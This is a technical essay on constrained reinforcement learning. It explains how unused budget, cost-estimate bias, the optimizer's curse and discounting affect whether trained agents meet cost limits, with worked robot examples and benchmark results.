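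Poor exploration can leave slack even when the multiplier is right, because the agent never discovers how to earn more reward with the rest of its budget. Tomilin and colleagues tested this in Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. They compared two agents with the same cost budget of 5 and the same total amount of training. The agent trained only on level 3 earned a reward of 6.65 at a cost of 3.89, while the agent that divided its training equally between the three levels earned 18.82 at a cost of 4.90. The first agent's slack therefore came from what it had failed to learn.

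Agents can also settle in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that keeping the budget fixed throughout training encourages overcautious local optima. Their method, ACPO, starts with a larger budget, then alternates between maximising reward under the current budget and minimising cost without losing that reward. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot with eight cost limits, each set to 2. Every algorithm kept all eight costs below their limits, but ACPO earned a normalised reward of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian therefore left part of its budget unspent without having found the best policy.

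ACPO can be overcautious too. In a task where a simulated robot moves in a circle, with a cost limit of 25, ACPO earned a reward of 27.08 at a cost of 1.12, while CPO earned 32.69 at a cost of 12.88. Across runs, the standard deviation of CPO's cost was 13.44, but that of its reward was only 0.46. This suggests that much of the budget had little value in this task, and that ACPO lost reward by staying close to zero cost.

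Some designers deliberately make the cost estimate too high, for example by training two cost critics and using the higher prediction. If the estimate is 3 too high, the robot stops at a true cost of 22 when its estimated cost reaches 25. That margin reduces its reward by 3 × 0.05 = 0.15.

### More reward at a quarter of the cost

In HASARD's Armament Burden task, the agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone. Heavier weapons earn more, but a load above the agent's capacity slows the agent down and incurs a cost. An agent carrying 50 per cent more than its capacity moves at half speed. It incurs a cost of 0.5 on each step when it picks up a weapon and 0.05 on every other step. A thousand steps with that load would use up the budget of 50.

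Overloading can therefore reduce reward as well as raise cost, because a slow agent makes fewer deliveries. The level 1 results show how large this effect can be:

| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 9.68 | 109.30 |
| PPOPID | 8.99 | 49.79 |
| Structural Dual Adaptation | 19.46 | 12.80 |
| Human player | 18.60 | 42.83 |

PPOPID spent almost exactly its whole budget, as an optimal policy would if the limit were binding. But Structural Dual Adaptation, a 2026 method by Yu and colleagues, earned more than twice as much reward at about a quarter of the cost, so PPOPID's policy was far from optimal. Its multiplier had brought the cost to the limit, which can happen even when the policy is poor.

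Yu and colleagues took the PPOPID results from three archived runs rather than repeating them, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the standard deviations over the new method's five runs imply that every run had a reward of at least 15 and a cost of at most 31.

One run of the original HASARD fixed-penalty agent also seems to have found a much better policy. The agent's average reward was only 5.47, but the standard deviation over its three archived runs was 7.73. Since rewards can't be negative, one run must have earned at least 14 and the other two very little. The average cost was 3.67, so no run had a cost above 11. This suggests that good policies existed but were hard to find.

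A local optimum is a plausible explanation. An agent that carries slightly less per trip delivers less each time, and may gain enough speed to compensate only when its load is close to capacity. Tomilin and colleagues also report that none of their agents learned to drop heavy weapons far from the delivery zone, although they had an action for it and the human player could use that strategy.

On the benchmark, Structural Dual Adaptation earned more reward than PPOPID at a lower cost in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and level. When the limit is binding, theory predicts that an optimal policy's cost will equal the limit, but a policy whose cost equals the limit is not necessarily optimal.

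Staying below the limit can also reduce the new method's reward. In Volcanic Venture at level 1, the new method earned a reward of 44.49 at a cost of 29.49, under a budget of 50. Unconstrained PPO earned 51.64 at a cost of 172.93. Following PPO's policy in 14 per cent of episodes and the new method's policy in the rest would use the whole budget and earn about 1.0 more than the new method alone.

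### Three checks for unused budget

Under the standard update, if the multiplier λ is still falling, training has not finished, and the agent may yet use more of its budget. If λ has settled at zero, the limit no longer constrains the agent. The optimal policy may use less than the full budget, or the agent may be stuck in a local optimum. If λ is positive and steady, the cost estimate used to update it probably differs from the reported cost.

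The logged multiplier can be misleading when the method doesn't use the standard update. Structural Dual Adaptation can keep λ above zero while the cost is below the limit, and a barrier acts as a multiplier without appearing in the log. A single reading can also be misleading if λ is swinging, so the auditor should look at the whole final stretch of training.

When the agent can randomise and λ is the correct multiplier, the reward it loses is at least λ times the slack. For a robot that always takes Middle, this minimum is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. An overestimate of λ makes this figure too high.

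Comparing the agent with one trained without the constraint helps show whether the unused budget matters. If the unconstrained agent gets more reward but exceeds the budget, a mix of the two policies would get more reward than the constrained agent and stay within the budget, so training has not found the best policy. If the unconstrained agent stays within the budget, or gets about the same reward as the constrained agent, the unused budget is probably harmless. When there are several limits, removing them one at a time shows which ones matter.

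This comparison fails when the unconstrained run is poor. In Armament Burden, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 9.68 at a cost of 109.30, nowhere near the unconstrained optimum, given the reward of 19.46 at a cost of 12.80. PPO's results therefore don't establish that the limit of 50 must bind, or that PPOPID gave up only 0.69 in reward to stay within it. A useful second test is to continue training the constrained agent's policy while ignoring the cost. The mixing argument doesn't apply to a deterministic agent. Under a budget of 25, Middle is still the best single route, even though Fast earns more.

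Retraining with a slightly higher budget can show whether the limit affects an agent whose cost stays below it. If cost and reward both rise, the limit was still affecting the agent. For example, a robot trained with the barrier above would move from a cost of 23 to 25 when its budget rose from 25 to 27, and its reward would rise from 9.15 to 9.25. If neither changes, the limit probably has no effect near the current policy. If only the cost rises, the agent is using more of the budget without gaining any reward.

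An unchanged reward doesn't prove that the policy is optimal, because an agent in a local optimum may not benefit from a small increase in the budget either. A robot limited to one route gains nothing until its budget reaches 40. Noise can also hide a real gain. The new method in Armament Burden has a standard deviation of 2.14 between runs. With that much variation, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.4, so a gain of less than about 2.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

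A rise in reward can also mislead, because a looser budget may simply help the agent explore. The auditor should therefore measure the retrained policy's cost. If the retrained policy gets more reward and its cost is still below the original limit, the original agent failed to find a better policy that the limit already allowed.

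## Calculating the real violation from an error in the cost estimate

When training brings the estimated cost to the limit, the true cost differs from the limit by exactly the error in the estimate.

### The one-for-one rule

Write the estimate as the true cost plus a bias, b:

Ĵ_C = J_C + b

A negative b means that the estimate is too low. If training settles where the estimate equals the limit, then:

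true cost = d − b

An underestimate therefore becomes a violation of the same size, whatever the task or the algorithm. A cost critic's estimates can be systematically too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this problem. A sensor that misses some unsafe events also makes the cost estimate too low.

If the bias is the same for every policy, the agent effectively solves the original problem with a budget of d − b. An underestimate then raises its reward by about λ times the excess cost, or by less if the trade-off curve flattens between d and d − b.

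The rule changes slightly when the estimated cost settles below the limit:

violation = underestimate − reported slack

A negative result means there is no violation, which is the case whenever the error is smaller than the reported slack. In HASARD's Armament Burden task, the agent with a PID controller finished level 3 at a cost of 33.89 under a budget of 50, so even if that figure were an underestimate by 16, the true cost would still have been within budget. At level 1 it finished at 49.79, which leaves room for an error of only 0.21.

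If the unconstrained optimum's true cost is within the budget, no underestimate can cause a violation, because the agent would still choose the same policy. With a budget of 45, the delivery robot takes Fast, which has a true cost of 40, even if its sensor records no cost. An overestimate reduces the robot's reward only once the error exceeds the slack of 5.

In these formulas, b is the error in the estimated cost of the policy the agent ends up with. If the errors lie in the costs of single steps, b is their average, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Suppose the robot estimates every cost correctly except that of Fast, which it puts at 30 instead of 40. Under a budget of 25, it takes Fast half the time, and its true cost is 30. The violation is 5, half the error of 10 on Fast. An error on a route the robot never takes has no effect. The route through the crowded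 market earns 3 and costs 80, and even if the robot believed it cost nothing, Slow would still be better.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of the same form for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. The bound on the expected violation is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as training continues. The other is proportional to the error in evaluating policies from the recorded data, and more training doesn't reduce it. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it gives the form of the rule but not the exact one-for-one rate.

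### A robot that misses a fifth of its cost

Suppose the robot's sensor misses one pedestrian encounter in five. The three routes cost 0, 20 and 40 but appear to cost 0, 16 and 32. If the policy takes Fast a fraction f of the time and Middle otherwise, the estimated cost is 16 + 16f. Under a budget of 25, training stops at f = 9/16, or 56.25 per cent. The true cost is then 20 + 20 × 0.5625 = 31.25.

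The estimate misses 20 per cent of the true cost, so the agent behaves as if its budget were 25/0.8 = 31.25 instead of 25. The violation is therefore 6.25, or 25 per cent of the budget, which equals the underestimate at that policy (20 per cent of 31.25). If the estimate missed half the cost, the true cost would be twice the budget. The robot's reward rises by 0.05 × 6.25 = 0.3125, from 9.25 to 9.5625.

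The logged multiplier is also wrong. It settles at 1/16 = 0.0625, because moving from Middle to Fast adds 1 to the reward and 16 to the estimated cost. Multiplying this figure by the true excess overstates the gain in reward by a quarter.

The table shows the same sensor at six budgets. Extra reward means the reward above what the best permitted policy earns.

| Budget | Share of Fast | Reported slack | True cost | Violation | Extra reward |
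|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 0 | 25 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 56.25% | 0 | 31.25 | 6.25 | 0.3125 |
| 32 | 100% | 0 | 40 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 35 | 100% | 3 | 40 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 100% | 8 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 100% | 13 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The row for a budget of 35 is the most likely to mislead an auditor. The training log shows an estimated cost of 32, a slack of 3 and a multiplier of zero, as it would if the limit didn't affect the agent, but the agent's true cost is 40, which is 5 over budget. The log is misleading in the same way at every budget above 32 and below 40. Reported slack is reassuring only if it is at least as large as any plausible underestimate, which here would require a slack of 8.

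Now suppose the sensor counts some encounters twice and overestimates every cost by 25 per cent. The routes appear to cost 0, 25 and 50, so under a budget of 25 the robot takes Middle every time. Its true cost is 20, and it loses 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 of reward.

Underestimating and overestimating cost are equally easy mistakes to make, but in a table of results an underestimate makes the agent appear better at its task, while an overestimate makes it appear worse. If a team compares two cost estimators by the reward of the agents they produce, and measures each agent's cost with the same estimator used to train it, the team will tend to prefer the estimator that is too low.

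### Rewards need the right order, costs the right level

Errors in reward don't cause violations in this way. Reward estimates only have to rank the policies correctly. If the robot's estimates are all 5 too high, it chooses the same policy as before. If they are all twice the true values, the multiplier doubles to 0.1 and the policy still doesn't change.

That order has to include mixtures of routes, so ranking the three routes correctly is not enough. Suppose the robot estimates that Middle earns 7 when it actually earns 9. The routes still rank Slow, Middle, Fast, but a coin toss between Slow and Fast now appears to earn more than Middle, 8 rather than 7, for the same cost. Under a budget of 25, the robot takes Fast in 62.5 per cent of episodes and Slow in the rest. It earns 8.5 instead of the 9.25 it could have earned, but its cost is still exactly 25.

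A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because training compares it with a fixed budget. Adding 5 to every estimate lowers the trained policy's true cost by 5, and doubling every estimate halves the true cost.

However, only part of the training program depends on this level. At a given λ, the policy update uses the difference in cost between actions, so a constant error in the critic cancels out. The multiplier update compares the cost itself with d. If a critic underestimates every route by 20 per cent but the multiplier update uses correctly measured episode totals, λ settles at 0.0625 and the true cost is 25. If the multiplier update uses the critic's output instead, the same error causes a violation of 6.25. The first step in calculating any agent's violation is therefore to find out which estimate the program compares with the limit.

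### Discounted critics and undiscounted budgets

Even an accurate critic has the wrong level for an undiscounted budget if it predicts discounted costs, so some methods convert the budget. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) assumes that unsafe steps fall evenly over an episode of N steps and replaces a limit on their frequency with:

discounted limit = frequency × (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

For long episodes, the discounted limit is close to the frequency of unsafe steps divided by 1 − γ. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) converts a per-step requirement on reward the same way. A budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is a frequency of 0.025, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted limit is 2.5. Comparing the critic's estimate with 25 instead would allow about 250 unsafe steps per episode.

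The conversion assumes that unsafe steps are evenly spaced, and it can be far off when they are not. An agent whose unsafe steps all come at the start of the episode reaches a discounted cost of 2.5 after two or three of them, about a tenth of what the budget allows. An agent that behaves safely at first can be unsafe on all of the last 630 steps and still have a discounted cost below 2.5, even though its undiscounted cost is about 25 times the budget.

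Optimisation favours policies of the second kind because a discounted constraint gives late costs almost no weight. An agent that can delay its risky behaviour without losing much reward can therefore do more of it within the discounted limit. It is unclear how often trained agents do this, because reward is usually discounted too, which favours collecting it early.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) avoids errors in the level of cost by using two measures of it. The critic learns a discounted penalty, which guides the policy, while λ is updated from sampled episodes scored on the original constraint. If λ settles at a positive value, the cost the designer specified therefore equals the limit. Discounting can still waste reward by distorting which costs the agent cuts first.

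CPO has no slow-moving multiplier to correct an error in the cost estimate. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls its discounted approximation "problematic when the cost constraint is undiscounted", and derives a version for average cost per step, with its own bound on the worst violation after an update. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) advises against discounted costs altogether, and argues that costs should be in real physical or monetary units so that nobody uses them to tune performance. This seems right for a budget that someone will audit, because a discount factor is a convenience for the learning algorithm, and a limit of 2.5 discounted unsafe steps means little to anyone outside the team.

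### Noise without bias

An estimate can also be right on average but vary from one batch of episodes to the next. Primal-dual training handles this kind of error well because each round uses new episodes, so the errors push λ up about as often as down and largely cancel over a long run. A bias doesn't cancel, because it pushes λ in the same direction every round.

Noise causes violations when a team relies on a single cost estimate. Suppose the team adjusts the share of Fast until one test of about 40 episodes gives an average cost exactly at the limit of 25, with a standard error of 1.5. The true cost is 25 minus the test's error. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the policy is over the limit about half the time. It has about a one in six chance of being over by more than 1.5. When it is over, the average excess is 1.2.

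Most of these errors would not matter for an agent with slack. If its true cost were 22, the test estimate would have to be two standard errors too high to put the reported cost over the limit.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

Teams usually train several agents with different seeds or settings, save many versions of each, and keep the best version that passes the test.

If a policy has a true cost of 27 and an unbiased test has a standard error of 1.5, the estimate must be at least 1.33 standard errors too low to pass a limit of 25. This happens about 9.12 per cent of the time. If the team tests ten such policies with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9088^10, or about 62 per cent.

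The problem remains even if some of the candidate policies are compliant. Where incurring more cost raises reward, policies over the limit earn more than those within it. If the team keeps the highest-reward policy that passes the cost check, an over-limit policy that passes because its cost was underestimated will beat a compliant one.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in decision analysis. If people estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best, its true value will on average be lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof also works for costs. Let i be the policy with the lowest estimated cost and k the policy with the lowest true cost. The true cost of i is at least that of k, and its estimated cost is no higher than k's. So the true cost minus the estimated cost is at least as large for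 i as for k. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for k, so it averages zero or more for i.

The effect grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard errors for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. If ten policies all truly cost 27 and the standard error is 1.5, the lowest estimate averages 27 − 1.54 × 1.5 = 24.7, which is within the limit.

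According to Smith and Winkler, the worst case is when all the options have equal true values, because even perfect estimates couldn't separate them. Constrained training tends to come close to this case because it pushes every candidate's cost to the same limit.

Shared errors weaken this selection effect. If all ten policies are evaluated on the same test episodes or by the same critic, their errors are correlated, and in the extreme case all ten pass together 9 per cent of the time. But a shared error is also harder to notice, because comparing the candidates doesn't reveal it.

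Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose a team knows from past projects that policies from its pipeline have true costs averaging 27, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An estimate of 24.7 with a standard error of 1.5 then gets half the weight, and the combined estimate is 25.85, which is over the limit. Ben-Haim asks where such distributions come from. A team with a new task may not have one. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes needs no prior, and in the example it reduces the chance of a false pass from 62 per cent to about 6 per cent.

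### How many episodes a sampled limit needs

Stochastic programming, the study of optimisation under random conditions, has a standard version of this problem. Wang and Ahmed (2007), in *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs*, replace a limit on an expected value with a limit on the average of N random samples. For a finite set of candidates, they ask for two things to hold with probability at least 1 − β. Every candidate that passes the sampled limit must be within ε of the true limit, and every candidate with a true slack of at least ε must pass. This is sure to happen if:

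N ≥ (2σ²/ε²) × log(2 × number of candidates / β)

Here σ is the largest standard deviation of the sampled quantity. For the robot's mixtures of Middle and Fast, σ is at most 10. With ten candidate mixtures, a tolerance of 2 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 300 episodes for each candidate. With 1,000 candidates, it gives about 530 for each. Halving the tolerance to 1 increases the number per candidate much more, to about 1,200 even with only ten candidates.

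When the candidates form a continuous set, the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters, so for a neural network the formula requires far more episodes than anyone could run. Wang and Ahmed acknowledge that their estimates can be overly conservative in practice. They propose the simpler procedure of solving the problem with a moderate sample, then testing the solution on a much larger, independent one. If the solution doesn't pass by a comfortable number of standard errors, they suggest lowering the limit slightly and solving again. This is often necessary because a solution found at the nominal limit with a moderate sample may well violate the true constraint.

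One test of the procedure used a portfolio of shares with a limit on the average loss in the worst cases. Each solution was found with 2,000 samples and tested with 50,000, and had to pass by two standard errors. In eight of ten runs, the accepted solution met the true limit with an estimated probability above 99.5 per cent. In one case described in detail, it came within 1.06 per cent of the best possible objective. Each retry adds another chance that a solution violating the limit will pass the test, but requiring a margin of two standard errors keeps that risk small for a handful of retries.

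### An optimiser selects errors too

A training algorithm compares far more policies than any team does, and it also favours those whose costs are underestimated. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured this effect outside reinforcement learning. They optimised designs for two chemical plants and a water network, using a learned model of a constraint instead of a computationally intensive simulation. They then added a safety margin large enough to cover the model's error for about 90 per cent of random designs.

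The margin hardly reduced violations. The optimiser's chosen design broke the true constraint in 48.8, 36.6 and 50.7 per cent of cases on the three problems without the margin, and in 48.5, 35.2 and 48.5 per cent with it. In a further study on the two chemical plants, a margin that covered about 90 per cent of random designs covered as few as 17 per cent of those the optimiser chose.

An example from their proof shows how this can happen. A design consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and the true constraint is u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint is only v ≤ 1, so its error is u. A margin of 0.9 covers this error in 90 per cent of random designs and tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1. An optimiser that maximises both numbers then chooses u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the true constraint every time.

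Thind and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply inaccurate near the limit. They compared the chosen designs with random designs equally close to the limit. In almost every run, the margin covered the chosen designs less often than the random ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimiser away from the limit, coverage rose to 100 per cent in 28 of 30 runs. Both results suggest that the optimiser's choice of designs caused the lower coverage.

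These percentages come from single designs and fixed models, so they don't carry over to trained agents. An agent that keeps collecting episodes with its current policy gets new data where it has moved, which should correct many of these errors, while an agent that learns from fixed recordings gets no such correction. In either case, a critic's average error on old data is poor evidence about its error for the final policy.

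### What certainty costs

Some theory quantifies how much harder it is to meet a limit strictly than to meet it approximately. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study problems with S states and A actions, where the learner can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may fall short of the best reward by ε and may also exceed the limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, only the reward may fall short. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples required are:

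relaxed: SA / [(1 − γ)³ε²]

strict: SA / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²]

Here ζ, the Slater constant, is the slack of the policy with the lowest cost. The relaxed figure is the same as for an unconstrained problem. Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the strict figure, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case.

By the one-for-one rule, a learner that wants to be sure of meeting the limit must aim below it by at least its error in estimating cost. This margin reduces reward by about λ times its size. Total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ) here, so under Slater's condition λ is at most 1/[(1 − γ)ζ]. To keep the loss below ε, the margin can be no larger than about ε(1 − γ)ζ, so the error in the cost estimate can be no larger than that either. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which gives the extra factor of 1/[(1 − γ)²ζ²].

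If the discounted limit is 2.5, γ = 0.99, and the lowest-cost policy has zero cost, then ζ is 2.5 and the factor is 1,600. The factor describes how the hardest problems scale and doesn't predict what a particular task will require. When λ is small, as it is for the robot, a wide margin loses little reward and strict compliance is much less demanding.

The same separation appears in later work on other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) proves that strict feasibility multiplies the required sample size by a factor of 1/ζ² for long-run averages, again with a matching lower bound. With 25 unsafe steps allowed per 1,000, ζ is at most 0.025, so this factor is also at least 1,600. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos,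 2025) extends the discounted case to several limits. Its sample size grows in proportion to the number of limits under relaxed feasibility and to the cube of that number under strict feasibility. The paper proves no lower bound for the cube, so a better method might reduce it.

### Violations that cancel

Other guarantees cover the whole of training, and they depend on how the theorem adds up violations. One measure sums the difference between each policy's expected cost and the limit:

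Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

Another counts only the policies that are over the limit:

Σ [J_C(π_k) − d]₊

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) points out that the first sum allows "error cancellations", where slack in one episode offsets a violation in another. For the robot that alternates between one round on Fast and three on Middle, after 400 rounds under a budget of 25, the first sum is zero and the second is 1,500. Reward cancels in the same way, so by the first kind of measure this robot has learned the problem perfectly.

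Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do not consider such behaviour safe in practice. They show that a bound on the second sum, unlike a bound on the first, caps how many episodes can exceed the limit by a given amount. If the second sum is at most C√K after K episodes, then at most C√K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With C = 10 and K = 10,000, for example, at most 200 episodes, or 2 per cent, can be over by 5 or more.

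Their algorithm achieves a bound of this form by adding a quadratic penalty that damps the swings between policies. It needs to start with a policy known to be strictly within the limit. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later obtained bounds that also grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

A stricter standard allows no policy over the limit at any point in training. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism*, meet this standard with high probability by deliberately overestimating costs. They add one allowance for noise in the observed costs and another for uncertainty about where each action leads, and both shrink as the agent gathers data. The method also needs a safe baseline policy, and the bound on the agent's lost reward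 is inversely proportional to that baseline's slack. The slack is 25 if the robot starts from Slow, but 5 if the only safe route it knows is Middle, which makes the bound five times as large.

Even this guarantee assumes that observed costs are right on average, because Yu, Lee and colleagues model each observation as the true cost plus zero-mean noise. A sensor that misses one encounter in five violates that assumption. As the allowances shrank, the robot's estimated cost would approach 25 from below, while its true cost would approach 31.25.

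## Checking whether the cost estimate is too low

Training can make a cost estimate too low even when every recorded cost is correct, because an agent that looks for low-cost actions tends to find those whose cost it underestimates.

### Why choosing low-cost actions lowers the estimate

The optimizer's curse applies to single actions as well as to whole policies. Suppose a policy picks whichever of two equally costly actions has the lower predicted cost, and the cost critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The lower prediction equals the average of the two predictions minus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased and the expected gap is 2σ/√π, so the lower prediction is too low by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average.

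A constrained agent doesn't minimise cost alone, however. It maximises reward minus λ times cost, so errors in the predicted reward also affect its choice. If two actions are truly equal in both respects, and the reward errors are independent with standard deviation ρ, the chosen action's predicted cost is too low by:

λσ² / √(π(ρ² + λ²σ²))

The bias is zero at λ = 0 because predicted costs do not affect the choice. It is 0.40σ when λσ equals ρ and approaches 0.56σ as λ grows. The bias is therefore largest when λ is high, which is usually during or just after a violation.

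Critics can then build on their own errors. A critic usually learns by bootstrapping, where the training target for one step is that step's cost plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the next step. Suppose the choice of action lowers the next prediction by b at every step. The total bias B then satisfies B = γ(b + B), so:

B = γb / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, B is 99 times b. If σ is only 0.1, b is 0.056 and B, the total bias, is 5.6. That is more than twice the discounted limit of 2.5, which corresponds to 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

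Real biases are usually smaller than this, because actions rarely tie at every step. New episodes also correct some of the errors, though less so for off-policy agents, which learn partly from experience collected by earlier policies.

### Measured underestimation

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) checked the cost predictions of the critic in SAC-Lag, which adds a multiplier to the off-policy SAC algorithm. During training they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent kept to its cost limit poorly.

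More training on the same data doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of updates per environment step for several other off-policy methods, reward improved but constraint satisfaction did not.

The bias also affects agents that learn only from their latest episodes. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) compared the cost estimates from the critics of CPO and PID Lagrangian with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes. Both critics' estimates were consistently too low across the tested environments.

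Rare, high-cost episodes can make even these averages noisy. For the earlier policy, which incurs a cost of 250 in a tenth of episodes, the standard error of the average cost is 7.5 over 100 episodes and 2.4 over 1,000. Noise of that size could make the estimate look too low in one comparison, but it could not explain a gap in the same direction throughout training.

Simsir and colleagues report a much larger error in their own version of SAC-Lag. Each step cost 0 or 1 and γ was 0.99, so the discounted cost had to lie between 0 and 100. Without a lower bound on the critic's output, its cost estimate fell to about −800, and the agent's reward collapsed.

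Ordinary selection noise can't easily explain an error that large. By the formula above, b would have to be at least 8, although no step can cost more than 1. A feedback loop is a more likely explanation. The policy moves towards actions with very low predicted costs, including actions it has rarely tried, and those predictions then become training targets. Simsir and colleagues stopped the collapse by preventing the critic's predictions from falling below zero. This rules out impossible values but would still allow a prediction of 0 for a true cost of 20.

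### Two ways a biased estimate affects training

A biased critic can make the policy update penalize the wrong actions. If the cost estimate in the multiplier update is too low, training settles at a true cost above the limit.

Suppose the delivery robot's critic predicts a cost of 10 for Fast instead of 40, but is right about the other routes. If the multiplier update also uses the critic, every mixture of routes has a predicted cost of at most 20. With a budget of 25, λ falls to zero and the robot takes Fast every time, at a true cost of 40.

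If the multiplier update uses measured episode costs instead, λ rises as long as the robot keeps taking Fast. The robot never chooses Middle, because Fast appears to offer more reward at a lower cost. At λ = 0.4, Slow and Fast appear equally good. If training settles there, the robot takes Fast in 62.5 per cent of episodes and Slow in the rest. Its true cost is 25, but it earns 8.5 instead of 9.25.

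The table compares this error with one that lowers every prediction by 5.

| Error in the critic | Multiplier uses measured costs | Multiplier uses the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Every route 5 too low | cost 25, reward 9.25 | cost 30, reward 9.50 |
| Only Fast too low, by 30 | cost 25, reward 8.50 | cost 40, reward 10 |

When the algorithm updates λ from measured costs, λ keeps changing until the measured cost reaches the limit, even though the critic's estimates are still wrong. A constant error in those estimates then does no harm, because it cancels when the agent compares actions.

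Methods differ in how they obtain the level of cost. Wu and colleagues update λ from their critics' predictions, averaged over stored states and actions, so a biased critic can affect the updates to both λ and the policy. PID Lagrangian uses measured episode costs. CPO starts from the measured cost of the current policy and adds the critic's estimate of how an update will change it. A constant underestimate by the critic therefore can't explain lasting violations in CPO or PID Lagrangian. The critic can cause them only if its errors differ between actions or keep changing during training. The 2025 paper attributes violations directly to an underestimated cost and leaves out this condition.

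### What measured episode costs leave uncorrected

With a step size of 0.0001, the robot that underestimates only Fast has to exceed its budget by 15 for about 267 rounds before the multiplier λ reaches 0.4 and the correction is complete. With an accurate critic, λ passes 0.05 after 34 rounds. If λ is capped below 0.4, the correction never finishes.

Even after λ has settled, uneven errors in the cost estimate make the agent lose reward by reducing cost in the wrong places. If the critic's errors change with the policy, λ also has to keep changing and may never catch up.

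Using measured costs also controls the agent's behaviour only in training. In testing, Simsir and colleagues remove the exploration noise, and the agent takes whichever of 32 candidate actions has the highest predicted value. They report that test and training costs can differ appreciably.

An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot run new episodes to check its cost estimate. Guo and colleagues instead train their offline cost critic to make pessimistic estimates.

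One experiment suggests that the choice of critic matters even when λ is updated from measured costs. Simsir and colleagues normally penalise their agent using a prediction between 0 and 1, which is higher when an unsafe step is more likely or expected sooner. In a task where a small car drives to goals among hazards, they replaced this prediction with an ordinary discounted cost critic and rescaled the penalty to keep its average size the same. The agent then violated its limit more and earned less reward, but the two critics predict different things, so the result doesn't show that underestimating costs caused the difference.

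### Upper confidence bounds from several critics

A drop in violations after raising the cost estimate is weak evidence that underestimation caused them. By the one-for-one rule, raising the estimate that training compares with the limit lowers the true cost even if the original estimate was correct. The evidence is stronger if the raised estimate also agrees with measured costs and the agent ends up near its limit, not far below it.

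Wu and colleagues train four to six cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. They replace the single prediction with an upper confidence bound:

bound = mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

If four critics predict costs of 22, 24, 26 and 28, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 2.24. With k = 0.5, adding k standard deviations to the mean gives a bound of 26.1. The critics' predictions tend to vary more where they have little data, so the agent uses higher cost estimates for unfamiliar actions.

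Setting k to zero led to significantly more violations. On two Safety Gym tasks, the agent without the bound never settled on a policy within the cost limit. Raising k generally lowered the cost, but raising it too far reduced reward. With the full method, in one of the two tasks shown in detail, the bound started above the true cost and moved towards it during training. Training costs also moved closer to the limit. These changes support the explanation better than the fall in violations alone.

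In the other task, the bound didn't overestimate the cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unsafe events being rare there, which makes costs harder to learn. Disagreement between critics also can't reveal an error they all share. If all four predictions in the example were 5 too low, the standard deviation would still be 2.24 and the bound would be 21.1.

The full method, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), also adds a quadratic penalty that damps oscillations in cost. Without it, performance oscillated severely and the agent satisfied its cost limit less well, even with the confidence bound. Oscillation is therefore a second cause of violations in these experiments.

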